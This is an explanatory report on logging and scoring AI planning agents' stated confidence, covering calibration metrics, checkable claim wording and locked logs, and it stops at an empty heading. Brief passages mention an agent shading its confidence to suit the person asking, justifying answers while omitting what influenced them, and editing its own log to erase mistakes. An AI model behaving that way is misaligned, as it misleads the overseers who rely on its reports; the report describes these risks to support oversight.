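# Conviction logging: recording how confident AI agents are in their planning estimates

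## What a conviction log is and how stated confidence is scored

Conviction logging means having an AI agent write down how confident it is in each estimate it makes while planning, so that someone can later compare the stated confidence with what happened. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results. Suppose a company asks an agent to plan the migration of its customer records from an old database to a new one, and the agent estimates the cost at $40,000. A manager reading the plan cannot tell from that figure whether the agent worked from three contractors' quotes or produced a plausible number from very little information. The doubt that the figure leaves out is the estimate's hidden uncertainty, which exists whether or not the agent would report it if asked.

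A conviction log is a dated record of an agent's estimates, each with the confidence the agent stated at the time and, later, the outcome. An entry is settled once someone records its outcome, and only settled entries count towards a score. "Conviction logging" is a descriptive label with no established literature or known origin. The nearest use of the word is in equity research, where AutoLab's *The number that has to mean something* describes a "conviction" between 0 and 1 for every stock analysis.

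### Relatives of the log

People recorded their confidence in predictions before the term "conviction log" existed. A forecaster's track record lists predictions with their probabilities and results. A decision journal records what a person chose, why, and how sure they were, while a calibration log keeps only claims that someone can later mark true or false. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, recommends that team members log their predictions before a decision, in the form "I'm 70% confident this feature will increase user retention by 5%". It points to Cosmic Bazaar, an internal UK government platform where thousands of civil servants anonymously submit forecasts about geopolitical risks and track their accuracy.

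In all of these, the confidence must be recorded before the outcome is known. *Grading your own predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author sells a related app, explains that once a person knows how a decision turned out, the confidence they remember has already shifted towards the result, and they cannot tell by how much. An agent that states its confidence with the invoice already in its context would presumably do no better.

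Existing software for agents already has most of the parts of a conviction log. The *Decision Log* in Agno, a framework for building agents, stores each recorded decision with a confidence between 0 and 1 and has fields for the outcome and a rating of that outcome as good, bad or neutral. Its documentation describes no step that compares the confidences with the outcomes. The agent also picks which decisions are significant enough to log, so the record may be an unrepresentative sample. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to store agents' decisions with their confidence scores and to flag a new decision if its confidence is far from the historical average for that type of operation. Because this check compares confidence only with earlier confidence, an agent that always claimed 95% but was right half the time would pass it.

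Stated confidence can be compared with results only if it is attached to a claim that can turn out true or false. "70% sure of $40,000" is not useful for this, because almost no migration costs exactly $40,000. The agent can instead give a range and the probability that the true cost falls inside it, such as an 80% interval of $34,000–48,000, or a probability for a yes-or-no claim about cost, time or quality. The claim can also be about whether the whole task will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) uses the term "agentic uncertainty" for forecasts in which one agent estimates how likely another agent, running on the same base model, is to complete a task successfully. These forecasts cover the entire sequence of steps rather than any single answer.

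### Stated confidence, spread and internal signals

Researchers gauge a language model's uncertainty in three ways, but a conviction log records only the agent's own report. For example, when asked how likely the migration is to cost between $34,000 and $48,000, the agent answers 80%. Researchers can also run the same planning task many times and measure how much the answers vary. Ten runs that all land between $38,000 and $42,000 suggest less uncertainty than ten that range from $15,000 to $90,000. A third way is to examine the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (word fragments) of its output, or the activity of its hidden layers.

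*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities, repeated runs and stated confidence as measures of an agent's uncertainty. Token probabilities cost nothing extra and have a basis in information theory, but providers of leading models do not consistently expose them, and their average becomes less informative over long free-form output. Repeated runs need no access to the model's internals, but ten runs of a long task cost about ten times as much as one, which Oh and colleagues consider infeasible for agents that work over many turns. Stated confidence works with any model and costs almost nothing extra, but no theory ties the stated number to how often the agent is right, and Oh and colleagues argue that an agent's growing, noisy context inflates it.

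A model's reported confidence and its token probabilities can also track different things. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer and report a confidence, then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Kumaran used models that do not reason at length before answering, so the result may not carry over to planning agents. If it does, a logged 80% could reflect an agent's readiness to go ahead more than its chance of being right, and would need to be checked against outcomes before anyone relied on it.

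### Scoring claims that come true or fail

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence come true. The Behavioural Insights Team illustrates this with a comparison from Morgan (2014). Nine physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 diagnoses, and they were right about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure. When US weather forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The team attributes the difference to feedback, which the forecasters often got within hours and the physicians much later.

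Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence separates claims that come true from claims that do not. An agent can have either property without the other, as illustrated by an invented log of four settled entries from the migration.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Outcome (1 = true) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new database accepts the old export format | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
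| The cost falls between $34,000 and $48,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The transfer finishes within six weeks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| No record needs correction by hand | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of settled entries, pᵢ is the confidence in entry i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if not. The four squared differences add up to 0.90, so the score is 0.225. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

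Published scores do not all use this scale. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general form of the Brier score that sums over both possible outcomes, which doubles every score, and reverses the sign so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats lower as better, as this report does.

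Mean confidence in the small log is 0.65, and the base rate, the share of all claims that came true, is 0.5. The agent is therefore overconfident by 0.15. People often show a gap of the same size. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review by Alba and Hutchinson (2000) that found average overconfidence of 15 percentage points across several hundred studies.

A single average can conceal errors that cancel, since an agent may claim too much on cost and too little on schedule. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts entries into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

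ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |mean confidence in group g − share of claims in group g that came true|

Here n_g is the number of entries in group g. Suppose the entries at 0.9 and 0.8 form one group and those at 0.6 and 0.3 form another. The high group has a mean confidence of 0.85 and half its claims came true, so its gap is 0.35. The low group has a mean confidence of 0.45 and half its claims came true, so its gap is 0.05. Each group holds half the entries, so the ECE is 0.20. It would be 0.15 with all four entries in one group and 0.40 with each entry in its own group. An ECE reported without its grouping is therefore hard to interpret, and a reviewer should fix the groups before looking at the outcomes.

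For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it needs no curve. Pair every claim that came true with every claim that failed, and count how often the true one had the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim had the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / (all such pairs)

The small log has four pairs of one true claim and one failure. The true claim at 0.9 ranks above both failures, which are at 0.8 and 0.3. The true claim at 0.6 ranks above the failure at 0.3 but below the one at 0.8. The true claim ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation would give 1, and random confidences would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.75 if the agent had halved them all.

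### Why calibration alone does not help a reviewer

Suppose a different agent had stated 0.5 for each of the four claims. Half of them came true, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its estimates don't help a manager who has time to check only one, because any claim the manager picks has an even chance of failing. The original agent was overconfident, but the claim to which it gave its lowest confidence, 0.3, did fail.

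Weather services call this kind of forecast climatology. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of predicting Seattle's maximum temperature on July 4 from the record of past July 4ths. They note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely, because they use no information specific to that day. An agent that knew about its company's past migrations could predict cost overruns the same way, without looking at the current plan.

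The Behavioural Insights Team argues that everyday judgement should prioritise calibration, since most people can learn it and few will become champion forecasters. That may well be right for training staff, but a manager with forty estimates and an afternoon to check five of them needs more than calibration.

The Brier score depends both on how well an agent's confidence separates true claims from false ones and on whether its confidence is too high or too low overall. It is a good summary, but it doesn't show which of the two caused a poor score. Suppose two of four claims come true, and an agent states 1.0 for both of those, 1.0 for one of the failures and 0 for the other. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of an agent that always says 0.5. The first agent separates the claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but is overconfident, with a mean confidence 0.25 above the base rate.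 The second doesn't separate them at all, but its mean confidence matches the base rate. A reviewer would want to treat the two agents differently.

The base-rate forecast is still useful as a reference. A skill score measures how much of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect score the agent has closed. For the small log, the skill score is 1 − 0.225/0.25 = 0.10, so the agent closed a tenth of the gap between a constant forecast of 0.5 and a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of cases, since an agent that plans routine migrations will tend to score better than an equally skilled agent that plans unusual ones. They also caution that skill scores can reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities that differ from her actual beliefs, although for the Brier version this advantage shrinks as the number of independent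 forecasts grows.

Oh and colleagues ran a pilot on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence discriminated between success and failure on the whole task.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.575 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.685 | 0.624 |
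| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.523 | 0.469 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.580 | 0.645 |

Most of these values are not far above chance, and neither signal is better in every case. Stated confidence had a statistically significant rank correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 in the telecom setting. The last row is based on very few failures. Oh and colleagues also averaged confidence over all the turns of a task rather than using a single forecast at planning time, and stronger models have appeared since. The pilot is a reason to measure discrimination in one's own log rather than assume it, but it does not establish how well planning estimates would predict success.

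### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives her a worse one. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes 70% worsens her expected score if she states 90% to look decisive or 50% to look careful.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the algebra is short. If she holds probability q and states p, her expected score is

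q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on what she states, and the first is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 if she honestly states 0.7 and 0.25 if she claims 0.9. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain distance between confidence and outcome. She would then expect 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

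Gneiting and Raftery use weather data to show how much damage an improper scoring rule can do. They studied 16,015 records of air-pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, and the typical forecast error was 1.55 times the typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery then multiplied the spread by a range of factors and found which factor scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under two improper rules with some intuitive appeal, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have turned already overconfident forecasts into near-certainties.

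A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster an incentive to report honest probabilities only if the forecaster is trying to score well. A language model that is only asked for a probability doesn't have this incentive unless a developer has trained or selected it on the score. In a conviction log, a proper rule therefore mainly helps the reviewer. When she compares two agents, or two ways of asking the same agent, on the same estimates, the rule will not systematically favour the one that exaggerates.

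### Scoring intervals

Cost and time estimates usually come as ranges. The simplest check is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value:

coverage = (intervals that contain the true value) / (all intervals)

A reviewer compares this share with the agent's stated confidence. If only half of an agent's 80% intervals contain the actual cost, the agent is overconfident. But an agent can easily reach exactly 80% coverage with uninformative intervals, by making eight out of ten absurdly wide and the other two absurdly narrow.

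The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), charges for width as well as for misses:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

The score for an interval from l to u is (u − l) + (2/α) × d, where 1 − α is the stated confidence level and d is the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the multiplier 2/α is 10. The agent gave an interval of $34,000–48,000, and the migration cost $56,000. In thousands of dollars, the width is 14 and the truth lies 8 above the upper end, so the score is 14 + 10 × 8 = 94. If the migration had cost $45,000, the score would have been 14. An interval of $30,000–60,000 would have scored 30 in either case, which is worse than 14 but better than 94.

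The multiplier makes the rule proper. Raising the upper end of the interval by $1,000 always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts up to 10 if the cost exceeds the old limit. Widening the interval therefore lowers the expected score only while the chance of a higher cost is above one in ten. The same holds at the lower end, so an agent minimises its expected score by leaving a 10% chance on each side of the interval.

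A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows that forecasting methods with nearly identical coverage can differ in quality. They generated a series whose volatility changed over time and used each of three methods to make 100,000 interval forecasts at the 95% level. Each method's intervals contained the true value between 94.98% and 95.08% of the time. The first method used the same interval at every step, which is the counterpart of always stating the base rate, and had an average interval score of 16.09 (with the sign reversed so that lower is better). The second had the narrowest intervals on average, at 3.79 wide, but its interval shrank to a single point when the series was most volatile, and it scored 10.64. The third method's intervals widened and narrowed with the actual uncertainty. They averaged 4.00 wide and had the best score, 9.55.

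Language models fail even the coverage check on some tasks. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small, inexpensive models for intervals on questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers expressed as powers of ten. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence did little to improve coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95%, and 64% at 99%. These models are well behind current ones, and trivia questions like these differ from project planning, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to a migration budget.

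GPT-4o-mini's interval score rose from 27.92 at the 90% level to 237.57 at the 99% level, with almost no change in coverage, mainly because the multiplier for misses increases from 20 to 200. Interval scores are therefore comparable only at the same promised level. They are also in the same unit as the estimate, so in a log that mixes a $40,000 migration with a $2 million one, the larger project will usually dominate the average. A reviewer can score projects of similar size together, or score the logarithm of the cost, as Epstein and colleagues in effect did by working in powers of ten.

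## Writing an estimate down so that it can be checked later

All of these scores need settled entries, and nobody can settle an entry that leaves open what would count as being right. The procedure for writing one has five steps:

1. Split the plan into separate estimates. The migration plan contains at least a cost, a duration and a guess that the new database will accept the old export format.
2. Turn each estimate into a claim with a threshold, a date and a named source for the outcome.
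3. Ask the agent how confident it is in each claim, and record the answer before work starts.
4. Lock the entry so that neither the agent nor its users can change it.
5. When the date arrives, look up the named source and record the outcome.

### Turning an estimate into a claim

Suppose the agent writes "migration about $40,000, high confidence", and the migration costs $56,000. One manager may argue that 40% over still counts as "about $40,000", while another would have allowed only 10%. Both are choosing a threshold after the event, and "high confidence" is not a number they can score. A usable entry would be "total invoiced by 30 June 2027 is at most $48,000: 0.9; 80% interval $34,000–48,000". If $56,000 has been invoiced by that date, both managers would have to mark the claim false.

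A reviewer can also check the two halves of the repaired entry against each other before anyone spends money. If the 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side, the chance of a cost at or below $48,000 is 90%, which matches the stated probability. If the agent had said 0.7 instead, the numbers would contradict each other, because the interval alone puts at least 80% of the probability at or below $48,000.

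The forecasting platform Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, asks authors to define their terms, specify units, name an authoritative source and a fallback, and work through edge cases. It also recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a claim passes if a clairvoyant who sees the future could say definitively whether it came true. "The migration goes smoothly" fails, because even complete knowledge of the migration would not settle what "smoothly" means. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus adds that dates should be absolute and that authors should decide whether they are forecasting what a particular source will report or the true answer. "Total invoiced" is a forecast of what the accounts will show. If the manager also cares about staff time, the claim has to include it and name the timesheets as a second source.

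If the project runs late, the repaired entry could still come true only because the work is unfinished and the contractors have billed just $30,000 by 30 June. To handle this, the agent can log a separate claim that the transfer will be complete by that date, or state in advance that the entry stays open until the final invoice.

Even careful people miss ambiguous wording. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to refine the terms.

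Design estimates also need to be specific enough to check. "The bracket is strong enough" can be rewritten as "the bracket carries 200 kg in the first load test: 0.8". The entry specifies the first test because an engineer who can keep redesigning the bracket will eventually get one that passes. It should also identify the drawing that the claim refers to, the date of the test and the report that will give the result. Finally, it should define "carries", for example as holding the load for ten minutes without cracking.

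Claims that something will not happen can be hard to settle. In the log above, the agent gave 0.3 to "no record needs correction by hand". If nobody keeps a list of corrections, a lack of reports could mean that no corrections were made or that no one wrote them down. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had this problem with obscure administrative events, because finding no trace of an event in a web search did not show that it had not occurred.

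A second agent can screen claims before anyone locks them. Bosse and colleagues used language-model agents to draft 14,073 forecasting questions and had other agents rate each one for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later settle it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. An expert checked a random 100 of these and found three that nobody could fairly settle for lack of usable data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures needed for the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The rate in a company's first log will probably be higher than both.

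### The fields of an entry

The table shows a complete entry for the migration's cost, with invented details.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Total invoiced by 30 June 2027 is at most $48,000, according to the accounts ledger | Fixes the threshold, date and source |
| Point estimate | $40,000 | Gives the size and direction of the error |
| Interval | $34,000–48,000 at 80% | Allows coverage and interval scores |
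| Probability | 0.9 | Allows a Brier score, ECE and AUROC |
| Main assumption | The old database holds at most 2 million records | Helps explain a miss |
| Evidence consulted | Three contractors' quotes; no past invoices | Separates researched estimates from guesses |
| Model and prompt version | Model name and release; prompt 3 | Keeps different set-ups apart |
| Time | 4 January 2027, 09:10 UTC | Shows that the estimate preceded the work |
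| Who asked | Head of IT | Lets a reviewer see whether confidence varies with the audience |
| Outcome | $56,000; claim false | Settles the entry |
| Reason for any cancellation | None | Explains why an entry has no score |

If the database turns out to hold 3 million records and the cost exceeds the estimate, the claim is still false even though its main assumption was wrong. The reviewer can use the assumption field to look for the cause. If the entry should be void in that case, the agent has to write the condition into the claim from the start, as in "if the database holds at most 2 million records, the total is at most $48,000". Metaculus similarly annuls conditional questions when the condition is not met.

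The evidence field matters partly because the kind of evidence can affect confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model without tools, with tools, and with tools after training to use them. They compared its mean confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, search raised mean confidence from 0.859 to 0.911, and training raised it further to 0.967. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, running code lowered it from 0.971 to 0.913, and training lowered it further to 0.890. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to search results being noisy and code giving definite feedback. However, the subject matter also differed, and the model had only about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The result is a reason to record whether an estimate came from web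 pages or from a trial run, but the figures can't be used to correct a current agent's confidence.

Having software fill in this field from the agent's tool calls is better than having the agent list its own evidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that a model can justify an answer plausibly while leaving out what influenced it. It also cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who showed that a model's reports can shift towards what the other party seems to prefer. An agent might therefore state more confidence to a manager who is keen on the migration than to an auditor, so the entry includes who asked.

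The log also needs the model and prompt version, because a change to either can alter the stated numbers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested five prompt styles on models that judged whether one variable directly causes another, and no style gave the best calibration across models and datasets. Sometimes step-by-step reasoning brought confidence closer to average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Small changes in wording may affect the scores less. In *Look It Up* (2025), two similar wordings of the confidence question gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 queries. But one wording could still give consistently higher numbers, so a reviewer should check for that before pooling entries from two prompts.

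### Locking the entry and recording the outcome

An agent that can edit its entries can erase the record of its mistakes, even without meaning to deceive. Suppose the first invoice is higher than expected and the agent updates the plan, replacing 0.9 with 0.4. When the migration overruns, the log no longer shows the original 0.9. The agent should instead put the new estimate in a new entry, with its own time and a link to the old one. The reviewer can then score the estimate that the manager relied on when approving the project, and score later revisions separately.

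The wording of a claim should also stay unchanged once the estimate is recorded. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after forecasting opens, because they could affect forecasts that people have already submitted, and it typically notes any changes on the question's page. The simplest conviction log is a file to which the software can only add lines, so the outcome goes on a new line with the same identifier as the estimate. Anyone with access to the file could still edit it by hand, so a copy should be kept where neither the agent nor the project team can change it.

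Someone other than the planning agent should record the outcome, using the source named in the claim. Automation can help, though it makes mistakes. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their questions and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to settle disagreements. Compared with the expert's 100 verdicts, the system gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two of the three questions that should have been annulled. The Gemini agents tended not to annul questions, and they often accepted search snippets without checking that the source was admissible. Newer models may do better. The expert, with AI assistance, took an average of 13 minutes per question, so forty claims would take nearly nine hours. Looking up an invoice total should be much quicker, which is another reason to name the source in advance.

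Some entries will never get a true-or-false outcome, and the log should record why. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but a key assumption has failed. The migration's cost claim would be ambiguous if the ledger were incomplete, and annulled if the company sold the customer database before work began. Neither kind of entry counts towards a score, but both must stay in the log, because cancelled plans may differ from completed ones in ways that bias the remaining sample.

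The record should also note when a run failed for technical reasons. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 ended when a provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A prediction that such a run would succeed was wrong, and the agent should arguably have allowed for crashes in its estimate, but a reviewer who sees only "failed" could mistake a software fault for poor planning.

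### From confidence in steps to confidence in a plan

A reviewer can learn little from a single confidence level for a whole plan. If a migration fails, an overall confidence of 0.6 doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the export format, the schedule or the contractors' rates. Recording a confidence for each estimate does show this, but it leaves open how confident the agent should be in the plan as a whole.

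Suppose the plan has five steps that must all succeed, and each has a 0.9 chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

so a manager who sees five confident steps is looking at a plan that fails about two times in five.

Steps in a real plan often depend on one another, and then the product can be wrong even if the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the standard formula:

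P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success for each step, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With both steps at 0.9, the result is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, which is 0.81 if the steps are independent, 0.855 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.9 if they always succeed or fail together. The range widens with more steps. The chance that five steps at 0.9 all succeed could be as high as 90%, if every failure has the same cause, or as low as 50%, if no two steps fail together. In the migration, heavy reliance on one export tool would raise the figure above 0.59. A shared budget could lower it if spending on one step leaves too little for the next.

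Multiplying the probabilities gives the exact answer if each one is conditional on the success of all the earlier steps. If the agent is 90% sure that the export will work, and 97% sure that each of the other four steps will work once the steps before it have, the plan's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.97⁴, or about 0.80. But a conditional estimate can't be checked if an earlier step fails. If each step has a 90% chance of success when all the earlier ones have succeeded, only about 66 of 100 plans reach the fifth step without a failure, so the log gains results most slowly for the last steps.

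Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that one failed step ruins the plan, but agents often retry. Wang and colleagues treat the product only as a baseline, both for this reason and because a failure can change the odds that later steps succeed. They cite a coding agent whose success rate for edits fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after one failed edit.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps. In chains of questions, they found weak evidence of a small positive correlation in one of four conditions. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a step's success was positively correlated with the success of all the steps before it for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' actual success rates underestimated the chance of getting that far without a failure.

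Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can also overestimate a plan's chance of success. In the chained-question experiment, the product gave predicted success rates of 0.65 to 0.91, but the actual rates were 0.29 to 0.42. Positive dependence between steps makes the product too low, so it cannot explain this overestimate, and the confidence in the individual steps is the first thing to check. The plan's overall success should therefore have its own log entry, with its own threshold and date, alongside the entries for its steps. Once enough plans have finished, a reviewer can see whether the agent's direct estimate or the product was closer to the actual success rate.

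### Existing logs and guidance

Product documentation shows that developers already build parts of this procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure works. Bernstein, a program that hands programming tasks to command-line coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, keeps a calibration log. According to its manual page, *Calibration (Brier score + reliability report)*, each record holds the kind of decision, a predicted probability, the time, and an outcome of 0 or 1 that stays empty until someone or something supplies it. The software can only add records. A report command calculates the Brier score and the ECE, using ten groups by default, and lists the predicted and observed rates in each group.

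This is close to a conviction log in form, but its probabilities come from the components that choose a model for a task or judge the finished work, and do not concern a plan's cost or duration. Bernstein's scheduling is ordinary program code, so the model-choosing component presumably calculates its probabilities rather than getting them from a language model. Bernstein records reasons in a separate decision log, which has fields for the rationale, the rejected alternatives and the inputs, but not for the outcome. The calibration log has no documented field for a decision identifier, so anyone who wanted to know why a prediction failed would have to match entries in the two logs by kind and time.

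Bernstein's guide to reading the scores labels a Brier score below 0.05 "calibrated" and one above 0.15 "miscalibrated". But even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. The bands therefore penalise uncertain work as well as poor calibration, and the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate within each group of estimates is a better guide.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* covers what to show a person who must approve an agent's decision. AWS considers the agent's confidence in its own output useful when the reviewer has to judge whether a recommendation is correct. It considers that confidence less useful when the reviewer has to decide whether to allow a high-risk action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it thought wrong. The reviewer then needs independent signals, such as policy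 checks and warnings of unusual behaviour. For example, the agent's confidence would help a reviewer judge a $40,000 estimate, but the reviewer would need independent signals to decide whether to let the agent delete the old database.

For the first situation, AWS recommends a computed "grounding score", which checks whether the agent's response is supported by the source material it was given. The score is neither the agent's stated confidence nor the probability that the response is right, so an estimate copied from an outdated quote could score well. AWS also tells developers to explain in plain language what a score means, since reviewers who see only a number may trust high scores too much. In a conviction log, the explanation of a 0.9 confidence could include how many of the agent's earlier claims at 0.9 came true.

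## How to ask an agent for its confidence

The confidence an agent reports depends partly on how it is asked. Anyone setting up a conviction log has to choose the format of the answer, when to ask, and which agent to ask. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but mostly on exam-style questions and coding tasks. Their results show how models tend to report confidence, but the size of the effects may be quite different for planning estimates such as a migration budget.

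### The format of the answer

| Format | Example answer for the migration | Scores available at once |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18 chances in 20 that the total is at most $48,000 | Brier score, ECE, AUROC |
| Interval or quantiles | 10% chance below $34,000, 10% chance above $48,000 | Coverage, interval score |
| Conviction rating | 8 out of 10 | AUROC only |
| Words | "Likely" | AUROC only |
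| Stake | 20,000 of a possible 100,000 coins | AUROC only |

A probability suits any claim that will turn out true or false, and it needs no conversion before scoring, but models use very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right.

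Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured discrimination, adjusted for each model's accuracy, with 1 meaning that the confidence used all the available information. A 0–20 scale beat the 0–100 scale for all seven models in this test, though the gains were small. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A 0–5 scale did worst. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 lowered GPT-5.2's result to 0.69, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top. The 0–20 scale still did better when the wording of GPT-5.2's prompt changed.

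A reviewer scoring an answer on the 0–20 scale divides it by 20 to get a probability. Each step is worth five percentage points, which is precise enough for most budgets but too coarse for a claim such as "the export loses no records", where 0.95 and 0.99 might call for different precautions.

A single probability that a migration will stay within budget does not show whether it might overrun by $500 or by $50,000. *QuantSightBench* (2026) argues for prediction intervals because the usual confidence scores suit multiple-choice answers and do not express uncertainty about a continuous quantity. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) uses a simple version, in which each prompt requests a point estimate and both ends of a 95% interval. Most replies without three valid numbers were requests for clarification or more information. A conviction log should keep such replies, because a manager can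 act on a question like "how many records are there?"

Asking for quantiles is more precise than asking for an interval. An "80% interval" doesn't specify how the remaining 20% divides between the two ends, so an agent could answer $34,000–48,000 and still put nearly all of that 20% above $48,000. The prompt can instead ask for the amount that the actual cost has a 10% chance of falling below and the amount it has a 10% chance of exceeding. It can also ask for both a 50% and a 90% range. If the 90% range isn't clearly wider, the agent is probably ignoring the stated level, as the small models tested by Epstein and colleagues seemed to do.

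### Ratings and words need a mapping

A conviction rating from 1 to 10 is easy to request and read, but 8 out of 10 does not mean 80%, because nothing in the request connects the rating to how often such claims come true. Until someone maps the ratings to probabilities, a reviewer can calculate an AUROC, which uses only the order of the ratings, but not a Brier score or an ECE, which require probabilities.

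If a log contains 50 settled claims rated 8 and 31 of them came true, an 8 has meant 62% for this agent and this prompt. The reviewer can assign 0.62 to later claims rated 8 and score those. Scoring the original 50 this way would make them look perfectly calibrated, because the 0.62 came from their own outcomes. Each change of model or prompt needs a new mapping, and a new log may have only two or three settled claims at some ratings.

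Words have the same problem, but the prompt can define them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases with a probability range for each, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). "Likely" meant 0.6–0.7. An agent may not use the phrases as defined, so whoever keeps the log still has to check them against outcomes.

Researchers can also assign numbers to the phrases afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaced seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. The numbers chosen affect the score. A false claim marked "very high" has a squared difference of 1 if the phrase stands for 1, but 0.81 if it stands for 0.9. With the even spacing, five of the six open-weight chat models had a lower ECE with words than with percentages.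 A different spacing might have reversed that, so the result is a weak reason to prefer words.

Asking for confidence in words may also make the answers less stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), adding verbal expressions of confidence to the prompt changed stated confidence more than changing the scale or individual words did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were the least stable, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

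### A fictional betting market

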